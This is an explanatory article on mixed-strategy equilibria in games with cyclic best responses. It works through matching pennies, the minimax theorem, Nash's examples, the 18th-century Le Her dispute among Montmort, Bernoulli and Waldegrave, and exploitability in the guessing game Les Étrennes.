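# Mixed-strategy equilibria in games with cyclic best responses

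## What are pure actions, mixed actions and best-response cycles?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a combination of choices, one for each player, that no player could improve on by switching alone. Often an equilibrium consists of definite choices. For example, if everyone drives on the left, nobody gains by driving on the right. Some two-player games have no equilibrium of that kind. Whatever the players choose, one of them would gain by switching, which would make the other want to switch too, and so on in a cycle. A penalty kick in football works roughly this way, since the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the kicker shoots and the kicker wants to shoot to the other side. Such games still have equilibria, but only ones that involve choosing at random, with probabilities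 that depend on the payoffs.

### Matching pennies

The standard small example is matching pennies. Each of two players puts down a coin, Head or Tail up, without seeing the other's coin. If the coins match, the row player (she) wins a dollar from the column player (he). If they differ, he wins a dollar from her. The payoff matrix has one cell for each pair of choices, with her payoff written first:

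| | He plays Head | He plays Tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **She plays Head** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **She plays Tail** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

This is a stage game, meaning a single simultaneous choice by two players. The word "stage" leaves room for the choice to be one step of something longer, as one penalty is a step in a shoot-out. (In a longer game the numbers in the cells also have to reflect what the step does to the rest of play.)

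A pure action is a single choice made with certainty. Each player here has two, Head and Tail. A best response is an action with the highest payoff against a given action of the opponent. Suppose both players show Head. He loses a dollar, and his best response to her Head is Tail, which moves play to the top right cell. Now she loses a dollar, and her best response to his Tail is Tail, which moves play to the bottom right cell. He then does better with Head, which moves play to the bottom left cell. There she does better with Head, which returns play to the top left cell, where it started. Each switch turns a one-dollar loss into a one-dollar gain, so it raises that player's payoff by two dollars.

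In matching pennies, the sequence Head (hers), Tail (his), Tail (hers), Head (his), Head (hers) is a best-response cycle because each action is the best response to the one before and the sequence returns to its start. A pure equilibrium is a pair of pure actions that are best responses to each other, so a sequence of best responses would stop there. The cycle in matching pennies passes through all four cells without stopping, so none of them is a pure equilibrium. In larger games, a cycle can run through some of the cells while another cell is a pure equilibrium.

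### Mixed actions and expected payoffs

A mixed action, or mixture, is a probability distribution over pure actions, such as Head with probability 0.6 and Tail with probability 0.4. Its support is the set of pure actions that get positive probability. A pure action is the special case that puts probability 1 on one action. Textbooks mostly use the term "mixed strategy", which means the same thing in a stage game.

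Players compare mixtures by their expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If he plays Head with probability q, her expected payoff is 2q − 1 from Head and 1 − 2q from Tail (Osborne, 2004, *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*). At q = 0.6, she gains 20 cents on average from Head and loses 20 cents on average from Tail. If she plays Head with probability p, her expected payoff is the weighted average of these two formulas, which simplifies to (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

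For fixed q, that expression is a straight line in p. If the line slopes up, her best response is to play Head for certain, and if it slopes down, to play Tail for certain. If it is flat, every choice of p earns the same. A mixture is therefore never the only best response. In matching pennies, the line is flat only at q = 1/2, where she earns 0 on average for every p.

A mixed equilibrium is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other, at least one of them mixed. In matching pennies, she wants the coins to match and he wants them to differ. If he plays Head more than half the time in equilibrium, she plays Head for certain, but then his best response is to play Tail for certain, a contradiction. If he plays Head less than half the time, she plays Tail for certain and he should always play Head, which is also a contradiction. He must therefore play each side half the time, and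 the same reasoning with the roles swapped shows that she must too. Neither can then gain by switching, so this is the game's only equilibrium.

When players choose pure actions, only the ranking of their payoffs matters, but when they randomise, the sizes matter too. Osborne considers a person who prefers outcome a to b and b to c. With payoffs of 10, 9 and 0, she would take b for sure over a gamble between a and c unless the gamble gave at least a 9 in 10 chance of a. With payoffs of 10, 1 and 0, which give the same ranking, a 1 in 10 chance would be enough. Game theorists therefore assume that each player has payoff numbers whose expected value ranks gambles correctly, an approach first worked out systematically by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Such numbers can represent any degree of risk aversion, but they don't fit everyone's choices. Osborne describes experiments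 with hypothetical millions of dollars in which a significant fraction of subjects made pairs of choices that no such numbers can represent. This problem mostly doesn't arise in matching pennies, because each player has only two possible results and it is enough to assume that each prefers a higher chance of winning.

### The value of a zero-sum game

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, which means the two players' payoffs in every cell add up to zero. One player's payoff is therefore enough to describe a cell.

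The security level of an action is the payoff it guarantees whatever the opponent does. For her, Head and Tail both have a security level of −1, since he might show the other side. Whichever pure action he chooses, she could win 1. So with pure actions she can guarantee herself no more than −1 and he can hold her to no less than 1, and the analysis so far does not determine what happens between these bounds.

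Some zero-sum games have no such gap. Change the rules so that she collects two dollars, instead of paying one, when she shows Head and he shows Tail. Her payoffs are now 1 and 2 in the Head row and −1 and 1 in the Tail row. The 1 in the top left corner is the lowest entry in its row and the highest in its column. Such an entry is called a saddle point, and in a zero-sum game it is the same thing as a pure equilibrium. She can guarantee herself at least 1 by playing Head, and he can prevent her from getting more by also playing Head, so neither has a reason to randomise. The original game has no saddle point, because each 1 is the highest entry in its row and each −1 is the lowest in its column.

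Mixing closes the gap, because if she plays each action with probability one half, her expected payoff is 0 whatever he does, and if he does the same, it is 0 whatever she does. The value of a game is the expected payoff that the row player can guarantee herself and the column player can prevent her from exceeding, so the value of matching pennies is 0.

That the two guarantees always meet is the minimax theorem, which von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of games of strategy"), proved for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. In Kjeldsen (2001), *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, a history of the result, the starting point is the gap just described. Von Neumann saw that a pair of pure choices at which the guarantees meet need not exist. His way round it was to let each player fix a set of probabilities and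 then draw the action from an urn. Write x for her mixture, y for his, and h(x, y) for her expected payoff. The theorem is then

max over x of min over y of h(x, y) = min over y of max over x of h(x, y).

The left side is the most she can guarantee, the right side is the least he can hold her to, and their common value is the value of the game. Rutgers University's *Von Neumann Minimax Theorem* states that the two sides are equal exactly when some pair of mixtures forms an equilibrium.

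Émile Borel published on such games before von Neumann, in the early 1920s, but did not prove the theorem. In 1953 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel deserved the credit for starting game theory. Kjeldsen also records a more substantive complaint, that the solution is too defensive because it gives the best a player can do in the worst case. The complaint has some merit. Against an opponent who shows Head 60 per cent of the time, playing half and half earns the row player 0, while playing Head earns her 20 cents a round. But she needs to know his habit to collect the 20 cents, and half and half guarantees her 0 without that knowledge.

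### Why simultaneous choice matters

In a simultaneous game, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they move at different times. University of Edinburgh's *Extensive Form Games* (2025) uses "simultaneous" to mean that players pick independently, unlike in chess, where one player moves and the other reacts. If the row player puts her coin under a cup an hour before the column player arrives, they are still playing matching pennies, provided he can't look. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Representation of Games* draws the game this way, as a tree in which one player moves and the other then chooses without knowing which branch he is on.

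Without the cup, he sees her coin and puts down the opposite side. He has no need to randomise, because he knows which action wins. She loses a dollar every time, so the value drops from 0 to −1. The MIT notes tabulate this version too, with the roles reversed so that the player who moves second wins on a match. That player has four plans instead of two actions, since a plan has to specify a reply to Head and a reply to Tail. Copying the other player's move wins every time, and this plan forms a pure equilibrium with either opening move. Columbia University's *Dynamic Games/Extensive-form Games* gives the same result with players called Bob and Anne. Bob moves first and gets −1, Anne matches him and gets 1, and Bob is indifferent between his two losing moves.

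More generally, in any finite game where each player sees all the earlier moves, backward induction finds an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, according to University of Washington lecture slides. The method starts from the last decision, picks the best action there, and works back to the beginning.

Randomising wouldn't help the row player in the open version either, because if she tossed her coin instead of placing it, he would still see how it landed. She has to hide the result of the toss, but not the odds. In the simultaneous game, she could announce beforehand that she will play half and half and still average 0.

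### When a mixture is forced

Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games. John Nash extended it in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) to games with any number of players, each with finitely many pure actions, and with payoffs of any kind. One combination of mixtures "counters" another if each player's mixture in the first earns the most that player can get against the other players' mixtures in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself, and Nash proved that there always is one. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gave an improved proof and the statement that people usually quote, "Every finite game has an equilibrium point." For two-player zero-sum games, this is equivalent to the minimax theorem. Each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, but this need not be true in other games.

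A game with infinitely many actions may have no equilibrium. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. Against any mixture, a player can push her chance of winning as close to 1 as she likes by naming a large enough number. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win with probability 1, which is impossible, so this game has no equilibrium, mixed or pure.

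Nash's theorem guarantees that the game has an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be pure, since a mixed strategy can put probability 1 on one action. Osborne shows that allowing players to randomise neither destroys nor creates pure equilibria, so checking every cell of the payoff matrix finds them all. If there are none, at least one player mixes in every equilibrium. This argument doesn't give the probabilities or establish that both players mix.

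It also doesn't require opposed interests. Here is the first example in Nash's 1951 paper:

| | α | β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **a** | 5, −3 | −4, 4 |
| **b** | −5, 5 | 3, −4 |

The payoffs in the top left cell add up to 2 and those in the bottom right to −1, so this is not a zero-sum game. The best responses still form a cycle. From the top left, the column player switches to β, the row player then switches to b, the column player returns to α, and the row player returns to a. No cell is therefore an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses a with probability 9/16 and the column player chooses α with probability 7/17.

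People often confuse this situation with one in which a game has a mixed equilibrium alongside pure ones. Osborne's example is a game he calls BoS, for "Bach or Stravinsky". Two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they go together, the one who prefers that concert gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different concerts, both get 0. Both going to Bach is a pure equilibrium, and so is both going to Stravinsky. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then end up at the same concert only 4 times in 9, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 that either would get if both went to the other's favourite.

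Another example in Nash's paper shows the difference more clearly. Two players choose between two options and get 1 each if they match, but lose 10 each if they don't. Choosing each option with probability one half is an equilibrium, with an expected payoff of −4.5 for both players, but the payoffs don't force them to mix. If one player credibly announces his choice, the other will match it and both will get 1. A row player in matching pennies who did this would lose her dollar.

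## Why does a cycle in a two-by-two game force both players to mix?

The first known calculation of a mixed equilibrium is about two hundred years older than the minimax theorem. Fillion (2015), in *The Eighteenth-Century Origins of the Concept of Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium in Game Theory*, traces it to letters about the card game Le Her that a few mathematicians and their friends exchanged between 1710 and 1715. They ran into a best-response cycle, argued about whether it made the game unsolvable, and calculated the right probabilities, but never fully agreed on what they had found.

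### Le Her

Pierre Rémond de Montmort posed the card game Her as an open problem in his 1708 book on games of chance. His *On the Game Called Her*, from the 1713 edition, contains the rules and many of the letters. In the two-player version, Pierre deals one card to Paul and one to himself from an ordinary deck, with aces low and kings high. Paul may keep his card or switch it with Pierre's, and Pierre can refuse only if he has a king. Pierre may then keep his card or switch it for one from the deck, but if he draws a king he must keep his old card. The higher card wins, and Pierre wins ties.

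Players want to keep high cards and get rid of low ones, so each needs a threshold, the lowest card he will keep. If Paul switches, Pierre has seen both cards and knows whether to draw (Vanniasegaram, 2006, *Le Her with s Suits and d Denominations*). Pierre's threshold therefore matters only when Paul has kept his card.

Fillion calculated Paul's chance of winning for all 169 pairs of thresholds. He then looked for dominance. One action strictly dominates another if it earns more against every action of the opponent, and nobody has a reason to use the worse one. Fillion crossed out the inferior thresholds, then the ones that became inferior once those had gone, and so on until two were left for each player. Paul has to decide what to do with a seven, and Pierre what to do with an eight. Montmort's table has Paul's chances in these four cases, here in units of 1/5525:

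| | Pierre switches an eight | Pierre holds an eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Paul switches a seven** | 2828 | 2838 |
| **Paul holds a seven** | 2834 | 2828 |

Pierre wins whenever Paul doesn't, so their interests are exactly opposed. (The two chances add up to 5525 rather than zero, but subtracting a constant from a player's payoffs changes none of his comparisons.)

Suppose Paul switches his sevens. Any card he keeps is then an eight or better, so Pierre should switch his eights, which limits Paul's chance of winning to 2828 in 5525. But if Pierre switches his eights, Paul can raise his chance to 2834 by holding his sevens. An eight beats those sevens, so Pierre should then hold his eights, which brings Paul back down to 2828. Paul then does better to switch his sevens, for 2838, and the cycle repeats. The differences are small, at most ten parts in 5525, or less than a fifth of a percentage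 point, but no cell is a pure equilibrium.

### The Abbé's circle

In November 1711 Nicolaus Bernoulli, a mathematician in Basel, wrote to Montmort that he had solved the game. He said Paul should switch sevens and Pierre should switch eights, which would give Paul 2828 chances to Pierre's 2697. Bernoulli also noticed that Paul gets the same 2828 if he holds sevens and Pierre plays his best response. He still thought switching was better, and left the reason as a riddle for Montmort.

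Montmort had earlier reached the same solution but had never convinced his neighbour, the Abbé d'Orbais. The Abbé objected that nobody could work out which cards Paul should keep without knowing which cards Pierre would keep, and vice versa. He thought this circular reasoning made a solution impossible. Another friend of Montmort's, an Englishman named Waldegrave, agreed with the Abbé.

Bernoulli replied that the circle was a fallacy, because it required Paul both to know and not to know what Pierre would do. In December 1712 he added that if there were really no right choice, Paul would have to decide by drawing a token from a bag with equal numbers of white and black ones, and Pierre would have to do the same with an eight. Paul would then win with a seven 774 times in 2550, compared with 780 times if he always switched it. Bernoulli concluded that leaving the choice to chance was a mistake.

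Bernoulli's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that Pierre keeps drawing tokens after Paul stops. If Pierre knows that Paul always switches sevens, he will always switch his eights. This doesn't affect Paul when he has a seven, but it hurts him when he has a card from nine to queen, because Pierre switches an eight that would have lost and gets another chance to beat him. Over all hands, always switching, as Bernoulli recommended, guarantees Paul only 2828, whereas tossing a fair coin, which Bernoulli dismissed, guarantees him 2831.

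Montmort came to agree with the Abbé. In November 1713 he told Bernoulli that he had thought for a while that some mixture of tokens might end the circular reasoning, but that he kept returning to it. He thought the difficulty was general, and posed Bernoulli a guessing game between a father and his son that led to the same circular reasoning.

### Which two-by-two games are cyclic?

Whether a two-by-two game has a cycle depends only on the signs of four differences. Write the payoffs like this, with the row player's first:

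| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | a, e | b, f |
| **Bottom** | c, g | d, h |

The row player compares a with c if the column player chooses Left, and d with b if he chooses Right. He compares e with f if she chooses Top, and h with g if she chooses Bottom. The game is cyclic exactly when a − c and d − b have the same sign and e − f and h − g both have the opposite sign.

If a − c and d − b are positive, the row player prefers Top against Left and Bottom against Right. If e − f and h − g are negative, the column player prefers Right against Top and Left against Bottom. The best responses then go from Top to Right, Right to Bottom, Bottom to Left, and Left back to Top. If all four signs are reversed, the cycle runs the other way. In matching pennies the four differences, in that order, are 2, 2, −2 and −2. In Le Her, with Paul as the row player and Pierre's payoffs equal to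 5525 minus Paul's, they are −6, −10, 10 and 6.

If there are no ties, each difference is either positive or negative, which makes 16 possible patterns. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*, sort them into three classes:

| Signs | Patterns | Equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a − c and d − b share one sign, e − f and h − g share the opposite sign | 2 | one, mixed |
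| All four share one sign | 2 | two pure, one mixed |
| a − c and d − b differ in sign, or e − f and h − g do, or both | 12 | one, pure |

In the twelve patterns of the last row, at least one player has a dominant action. If a − c is positive and d − b is negative, for instance, Top earns her more than Bottom whatever he does. She plays Top, he plays his best response to Top, and neither gains by switching. The most famous example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

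When all four differences share a sign, each player's best choice depends on the other's, but the best responses don't form a cycle. If all four are positive, both players want Top with Left and Bottom with Right, as in the concert game, where both want to go to the same concert. If all four are negative, both want Top with Right and Bottom with Left, as in Chicken, where each of two drivers heading towards each other wants to swerve if the other won't and keep going if the other will. Reversing one player's preferences in either game produces a cycle. If one of the concert-goers wanted to avoid the other, no pair of concerts would satisfy them both.

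A two-by-two game with a tie always has a pure equilibrium. Suppose a = c, so both rows give her the same payoff against Left. If Left is a best response to at least one row, that row and Left form a pure equilibrium. If not, he always prefers Right, and Right together with her best response to it is a pure equilibrium. The same reasoning applies when any of the other three differences is zero. So a two-by-two game has no pure equilibrium only if it is strictly cyclic.

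A zero-sum game is quicker to test, because it is cyclic if both entries on one diagonal are larger than both entries on the other. In Le Her, the entries on one diagonal are 2838 and 2834, and both entries on the other are 2828. The cycle depends on the deck as well as the rules, since Vanniasegaram found that both players have an optimal fixed threshold if the deck has only three, four, five or six ranks.

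### Why there is only one equilibrium

The payoffs matter only through the four differences. Subtracting c from both of her payoffs in the Left column and b from both in the Right column doesn't change how she ranks her actions. Her payoffs become a − c and d − b on the diagonal and zero elsewhere. Doing the same to his payoffs row by row leaves e − f and h − g on his diagonal. Lahiri (2026) proved that if the column player's diagonal entries in such a game have the opposite sign to the row player's, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which every action has positive probability.

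For two actions each, the proof is short. Let p be the probability that she plays Top and q the probability that he plays Left. Her expected payoff is qa + (1 − q)b from Top and qc + (1 − q)d from Bottom, so Top is better than Bottom by

q(a − c) − (1 − q)(d − b).

Left is better than Right for him by

p(e − f) − (1 − p)(h − g).

Take the case in which her two differences are positive and his are negative. (The other cyclic case becomes this one if the rows swap names.) As q goes from 0 to 1, her first expression climbs in a straight line from −(d − b), which is negative, to a − c, which is positive. It is zero at one point only:

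q = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

His expression falls from positive to negative as p goes from 0 to 1, and is zero only at

p = (h − g) / ((e − f) + (h − g)).

As in matching pennies, he must play Left with the probability q given by the formula in any equilibrium. If he played Left more often, she would always play Top, but his only best response to Top is Right. If he played Left less often, she would always play Bottom, but his only best response to Bottom is to always play Left.

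That probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so he is mixing. In equilibrium he must then earn the same from both actions, since otherwise he would drop the worse one. His payoffs are equal only if she plays Top with the probability p above, which also lies strictly between 0 and 1. This leaves only one pair of mixtures, and it is an equilibrium because both players are indifferent between their actions, so neither can gain by changing.

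Nash's first example, from 1951, works as a check. Her differences there are 10 and 7, and his are −7 and −9. The formulas give q = 7/17 and p = 9/16, as Nash found. Substituting q into her payoff from Top gives a formula for what she earns in equilibrium:

(ad − bc) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

In Nash's example, she earns −5/17. He earns 1/2, by the same formula with his payoffs e, f, g and h in place of her a, b, c and d.

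### Waldegrave's tokens

In Le Her, Paul's differences are −6 and −10 and Pierre's are 10 and 6. Paul should therefore switch a seven with probability 6/16, or 3/8, and Pierre should switch an eight with probability 10/16, or 5/8. Paul then wins with probability 2831.75/5525, or about 51.25 per cent. The best fixed rule guarantees him a probability of 2828/5525, so mixing wins him about seven more hands in every 10,000.

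Waldegrave found these numbers. Montmort had written a formula for Paul's chance of winning when both players draw tokens from bags, for any numbers of tokens. In a letter of 13 November 1713, which Montmort quoted at length to Bernoulli, Waldegrave gave Paul three tokens for switching a seven and five for holding it. He showed that Paul's chance was then 2831.75/5525 whether Pierre switched his eights, held them or drew tokens himself. He also saw that Pierre could stop Paul from doing better by using five tokens for switching and three for holding. So Paul can guarantee himself this chance and Pierre can hold him to it, which is the minimax theorem for this one game.

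Waldegrave nevertheless refused to call this a rule the players should follow. Another mixture would do better for Paul if Pierre made a mistake, and Waldegrave saw no way to calculate how likely a mistake was.

The argument continued in letters that Montmort never published. *Le Her and Other Problems in Probability* (Bellhouse and Fillion, 2015) translates the main passages. In February 1714 Bernoulli congratulated Waldegrave on settling the question. He explained that his own answer had assumed that each player sticks to a fixed card, and that he hadn't thought of the tokens. That August, Montmort wrote that three to five was the best advice he could give Paul, but that nobody could prove it was the best possible. Bernoulli asked him why, in that case, he wanted to give Paul any other advice. But in the same exchange, Bernoulli repeated his old claim that Paul should use equal numbers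 of tokens if he knew nothing about Pierre's plans.

In March 1715 Montmort said he would recommend three to five in print, but would quietly give Paul different advice if Paul were playing an ordinary opponent who was no mathematician. By May, Bernoulli maintained that three to five was the solution and that it fixed Paul's chances. In June, Montmort answered that Bernoulli had solved the problem badly or not at all, and that the dispute was starting to bore him.

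Bellhouse and Fillion conclude that Bernoulli and Montmort meant different things by a solution. Bernoulli wanted the best guarantee, and Montmort wanted the best choice against an actual opponent, which depends on how likely that opponent is to make a mistake. This seems right, and it means that Montmort was already complaining that minimax play is too defensive. His doubt that three to five could be shown to be the best advice was less justified, at least for a Paul who wants a guarantee, because Waldegrave's two calculations show that no other plan can guarantee Paul more.

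Historians have found it hard to settle who deserves credit for the solution. Many named James Waldegrave, the first Earl. Bellhouse and Fillion compared signatures on legal documents with the one on a letter to Bernoulli and identified the author as his uncle Francis, who lived in exile in France. Montmort later wrote that he had found the numbers first. He may have meant his general formula or a conversation that neither man recorded. Few people noticed the solution. Osborne and Walker (1996), in *A Note on "The Early History of the Theory of Strategic Games"*, point out that Isaac Todhunter's standard history of probability, from 1865, left it out. The statistician R. A. Fisher solved Le Her again in 1934, probably without knowing of Waldegrave, and G. T. Guilbaud seems to have been the first modern writer to spot the old solution, in 1961.

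### Whose payoffs set whose probabilities?

The formula for p contains only his payoffs, and the formula for q contains only hers. So if her payoffs change and the game stays cyclic, his equilibrium probabilities change but hers do not, which is called the own-payoff result.

In equilibrium, Paul's payoffs determine how often Pierre switches. Paul loses 10 by holding a seven if Pierre holds his eights, and gains 6 if Pierre switches them. Pierre switches his eights 5/8 of the time, so that Paul's possible loss and gain cancel out. Most people expect Paul's payoffs to determine his own mix instead, as Bernoulli and Montmort did. Bernoulli argued that Paul should always switch, since he risks less that way. Montmort thought that Paul should at least switch more often than hold, though he couldn't tell how much more often. In equilibrium, Paul holds five times for every three times he switches,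 and Waldegrave stressed that more of the tokens should be for holding.

Rasmusen (1996), in *An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies*, has an example loosely based on tennis. The server chooses which side to serve to, and the receiver chooses which side to prepare for:

| | Serve to forehand | Serve to backhand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Prepare forehand** | 9, 1 | 0, 10 |
| **Prepare backhand** | 0, 10 | 6, 4 |

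In equilibrium, the receiver prepares for a forehand with probability 0.4, and the server serves to her forehand with the same probability. Rasmusen then raises the receiver's payoff for correctly anticipating a forehand serve from 9 to 90 and changes nothing else. The receiver still prepares for a forehand with probability 0.4, but the server now serves to her forehand only 1 time in 16. Her expected payoff rises only from 3.6 to 5.625, because she gets the 90 in just 2.5 per cent of points. The server's expected payoff stays at 6.4.

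Suppose she reacted to the bigger prize by preparing for a forehand half the time. The server would then average 5.5 by serving to her forehand and 7 by serving to her backhand, so he would always serve to her backhand and she would never get the 90. She would then do better by always preparing for a backhand, which would lead him to serve to her forehand again, and so on. They can both have no reason to change only if she prepares for a forehand with probability 0.4. This result is a comparison of two equilibria, and experiments would have to test whether real players behave this way when a prize changes.

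The receiver's own payoffs matter if they change enough to break the cycle. If her payoff of 9 fell to −1, preparing for a backhand would be better whatever the server did, so her probability of preparing for a forehand would drop from 0.4 to 0.

In a zero-sum game, changing one player's payoff in a cell also changes the other's, so both players' probabilities move. Suppose the row player in matching pennies wins three dollars instead of one when both coins show Head. In the new equilibrium, both players show Head a third of the time instead of half. He shows it less often because her payoff from two Heads has risen, and she shows it less often because his loss has grown. She still benefits, since the value of the game rises from 0 to 1/3.

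*Comparative statics of mixed-strategy equilibria in noncooperative two-person games* (1984) starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark that raising an entry in a game of this kind makes the row player use its row less and the column player use its column less. The formulas confirm this for the two larger entries, but raising either of the two smaller ones has the opposite effect. For example, if she breaks even instead of losing a dollar when she shows Head and he shows Tail, she plays Head two thirds of the time and he plays Tail equally often.

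## When does a player lose by choosing one action for certain?

The guessing game that Montmort sent Bernoulli in November 1713 shows what predictability costs more clearly than Le Her does, because the stakes are larger and the arithmetic is simpler. It goes by the name Les Étrennes ("the gifts"). A father hides an even or an odd number of tokens in his hand, and his son guesses which. Bellhouse and Fillion give the prizes as four écus (silver coins) for a correct "even", one écu for a correct "odd" and nothing for a wrong guess. Montmort wanted to know what each of them should do and how much the father's gift was worth. He thought these questions were simple but had no answer. The son's winnings are:

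| | Father holds even | Father holds odd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Son guesses "even"** | 4 | 0 |
| **Son guesses "odd"** | 0 | 1 |

The father pays whatever the son wins, so the game is zero-sum. Both entries on one diagonal are larger than both entries on the other, so it is also cyclic. If the son guesses "even" with probability p, he wins 4p on average when the number is even and 1 − p when it is odd. These are equal at p = 1/5, where he averages 4/5 of an écu. If the father holds an even number with probability q, the son averages 4q by guessing "even" and 1 − q by guessing "odd". At q = 1/5, the father pays 4/5 on average whatever the son guesses. The son can guarantee himself an average of 4/5 and the father can prevent him from averaging more, so the gift is worth 4/5 of an écu.

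The son should guess even, which has the big prize, only one time in five. If he guessed even more often than that, the father could always hold an odd number and pay less than 4/5 on average.

### Security level and exploitability

If the son always guesses "even", the father can always hold an odd number and pay nothing, and if the son always guesses "odd", the father can do the same with an even number. Either way, the son's security level, the payoff he can count on whatever his father does, is 0.

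The exploitability of an action in a zero-sum game is the amount by which its security level falls short of the value. For either of the son's fixed guesses, it is 4/5 − 0 = 4/5. The father's fixed choices differ from each other. If he always holds an odd number, he never pays more than 1, which is 1/5 more than the value. If he always holds an even number, he may have to pay 4 every time, which is 16/5 more than the value. The same calculation works for mixtures:

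| Plan | Son wins at least (average) | Son's exploitability | Father pays at most (average) | Father's exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "even" | 0 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Always "odd" | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.2 |
| "Even" one time in five | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The father does better by always holding an odd number than by tossing a fair coin. If he tosses a coin, the son can win two écus on average by always guessing "even". So a player who randomises can be more exploitable than one who never varies his choice. This is a problem for Bernoulli's advice that a player of Le Her who knows nothing of his opponent's plans should use equal numbers of tokens. Following it lowers Paul's chance of winning Le Her by less than 1/5525, but in Les Étrennes it would cost the father up to 1.2 écus a round.

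A player also loses little by fixing his choice in Le Her, where each of Paul's two fixed rules has an exploitability of 3.75 in 5525. Both games are cyclic, so a player can't judge from the cycle alone how much he could lose.

### What a prediction is worth

Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses in the worst case. If the father keeps to his equilibrium mixture, the son averages 4 × 1/5 = 4/5 by guessing "even" and 1 × 4/5 = 4/5 by guessing "odd", so he loses nothing by guessing "odd" every time.

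The same is true of every pure action in the support of an equilibrium mixture, in any finite game. Milchtaich (2020), in *Best-Response Equilibrium*, states the general rule: a mixture is a best response exactly when every action in its support is one. (Why a player should then keep to the equilibrium probabilities is a separate problem.)

The son loses by choosing one action for certain only if the father can predict it. Suppose the father overhears the son's plan with probability π and otherwise plays his equilibrium strategy. The son wins nothing if his father overhears him and 4/5 of an écu on average if he doesn't, so he expects (1 − π) × 4/5, which is π × 4/5 less than in equilibrium. If π is 1/10, he loses 0.08 of an écu per round on average. A father who always holds an odd number has an expected loss of π × 1/5, where π is now the chance that the son finds out. In general, the expected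 loss from a pure action in the support is π times its exploitability, if the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy whenever he can't predict the player.

Drawing a token at the last moment protects the son because his father can't overhear a guess that the son himself doesn't know yet. Milchtaich describes randomising this way.

Acting on a wrong prediction can also be expensive. If the father expects his son to guess "odd", his best response is to hold an even number, but he pays four écus if he is wrong. On average, he pays less than the 4/5 of an écu he could have settled for only if he is right more than four times in five. If he expects "even", he can hold an odd number and risk only one écu, so he needs to be right only more than one time in five. Although the son's two fixed guesses have the same exploitability, "odd" is therefore the safer habit, because the father must predict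 it much more reliably to profit.

This gives the son a reason to mislead his father. He could guess "odd" until his father starts holding even numbers, then guess "even" and collect four écus. Montmort and Waldegrave had this sort of play in mind when they denied that such games could be solved. According to Bellhouse and Fillion, Montmort called it *jouer au plus fin*, meaning that the players try to outsmart each other. He had seen it in Brelan, a card game then fashionable in Paris, where good players adopted a certain style in small hands to mislead their opponents in big ones. Bernoulli granted the point in February 1714. He thought that a player could have a rule without always following it, since people sometimes play badly on purpose to deceive, and that no calculation could decide when they should.

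Suppose the son suspects that his father always holds an odd number, the fixed habit that costs the father least. If he is right, guessing "odd" earns him a full écu. If his father is watching him and can predict the guess, it earns him nothing. The equilibrium mixture earns 4/5 of an écu in both cases, so he should act on his suspicion only if he is more than 80 per cent sure of it. Fillion sees this reasoning as anticipating Bayesian game theory, in which a player assigns probabilities to the kinds of opponent he may be facing and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Montmort and Waldegrave were right that the son couldn't use mathematics to find the probability that his suspicion is correct, but he can use it to calculate the 80 per cent threshold.

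### When must both players mix?

In a cyclic two-by-two game, both players must mix in equilibrium. The same is true of a larger game if it has no pure equilibrium and every pure action has a unique best response.

To prove this, suppose she plays a pure action A in an equilibrium. Every pure action he plays with positive probability must then be a best response to A. The only best response to A is B, so he plays B for certain. Since this is an equilibrium, A is a best response to B. Then A and B are a pure equilibrium, but the game has none. So she can't play a pure action in equilibrium, and the same argument with the roles swapped shows that he can't either.

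To show that one player mixes, it is enough that the other has a unique best response to each of the first player's pure actions, so the two halves of the proof use different parts of the condition.

If a player in a zero-sum game has no equilibrium in which she plays a pure action, then each of her pure actions has positive exploitability. A pure action that guaranteed her the value would form an equilibrium with any of her opponent's mixtures that hold her to the value, which would contradict the assumption.

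### Safe actions in games with ties

Ties between best responses can make a pure action safe. Suppose the row player in matching pennies may also decline to play, in which case no money changes hands. Her payoffs are:

| | He plays Head | He plays Tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **She stays out** | 0 | 0 |
| **She plays Head** | 1 | −1 |
| **She plays Tail** | −1 | 1 |

The game has no saddle point, since neither 0 is the highest entry in its column and neither 1 is the lowest in its row. With pure actions, she can guarantee 0 and he can hold her only to 1. He can hold her to 0 by tossing a fair coin, and she can guarantee 0 by staying out, so the value of the game is 0. Staying out has zero exploitability, because he can't gain even if he knows for certain that she will do it.

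The proof fails for her because both of his actions are best responses to staying out. It still works for him because she has a unique best response to each of his actions, so he mixes in every equilibrium. In one equilibrium, she stays out for certain and he tosses a fair coin to choose his action, although his choice doesn't affect the outcome. If he played Head 60 per cent of the time instead, she would come in, play Head and gain an average of 20 cents a round.

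Staying out every time can still be nearly safe when the tie is not exact. Suppose she collects ten cents if she stays out and he shows Tail. He now has a unique best response to each of her actions, and there is still no saddle point, so both players must mix. In equilibrium, she stays out 20 times in 21 and plays Head the other time, and the value is 1/21 of a dollar. Staying out every time guarantees her only 0, which is less than five cents a round below that value.

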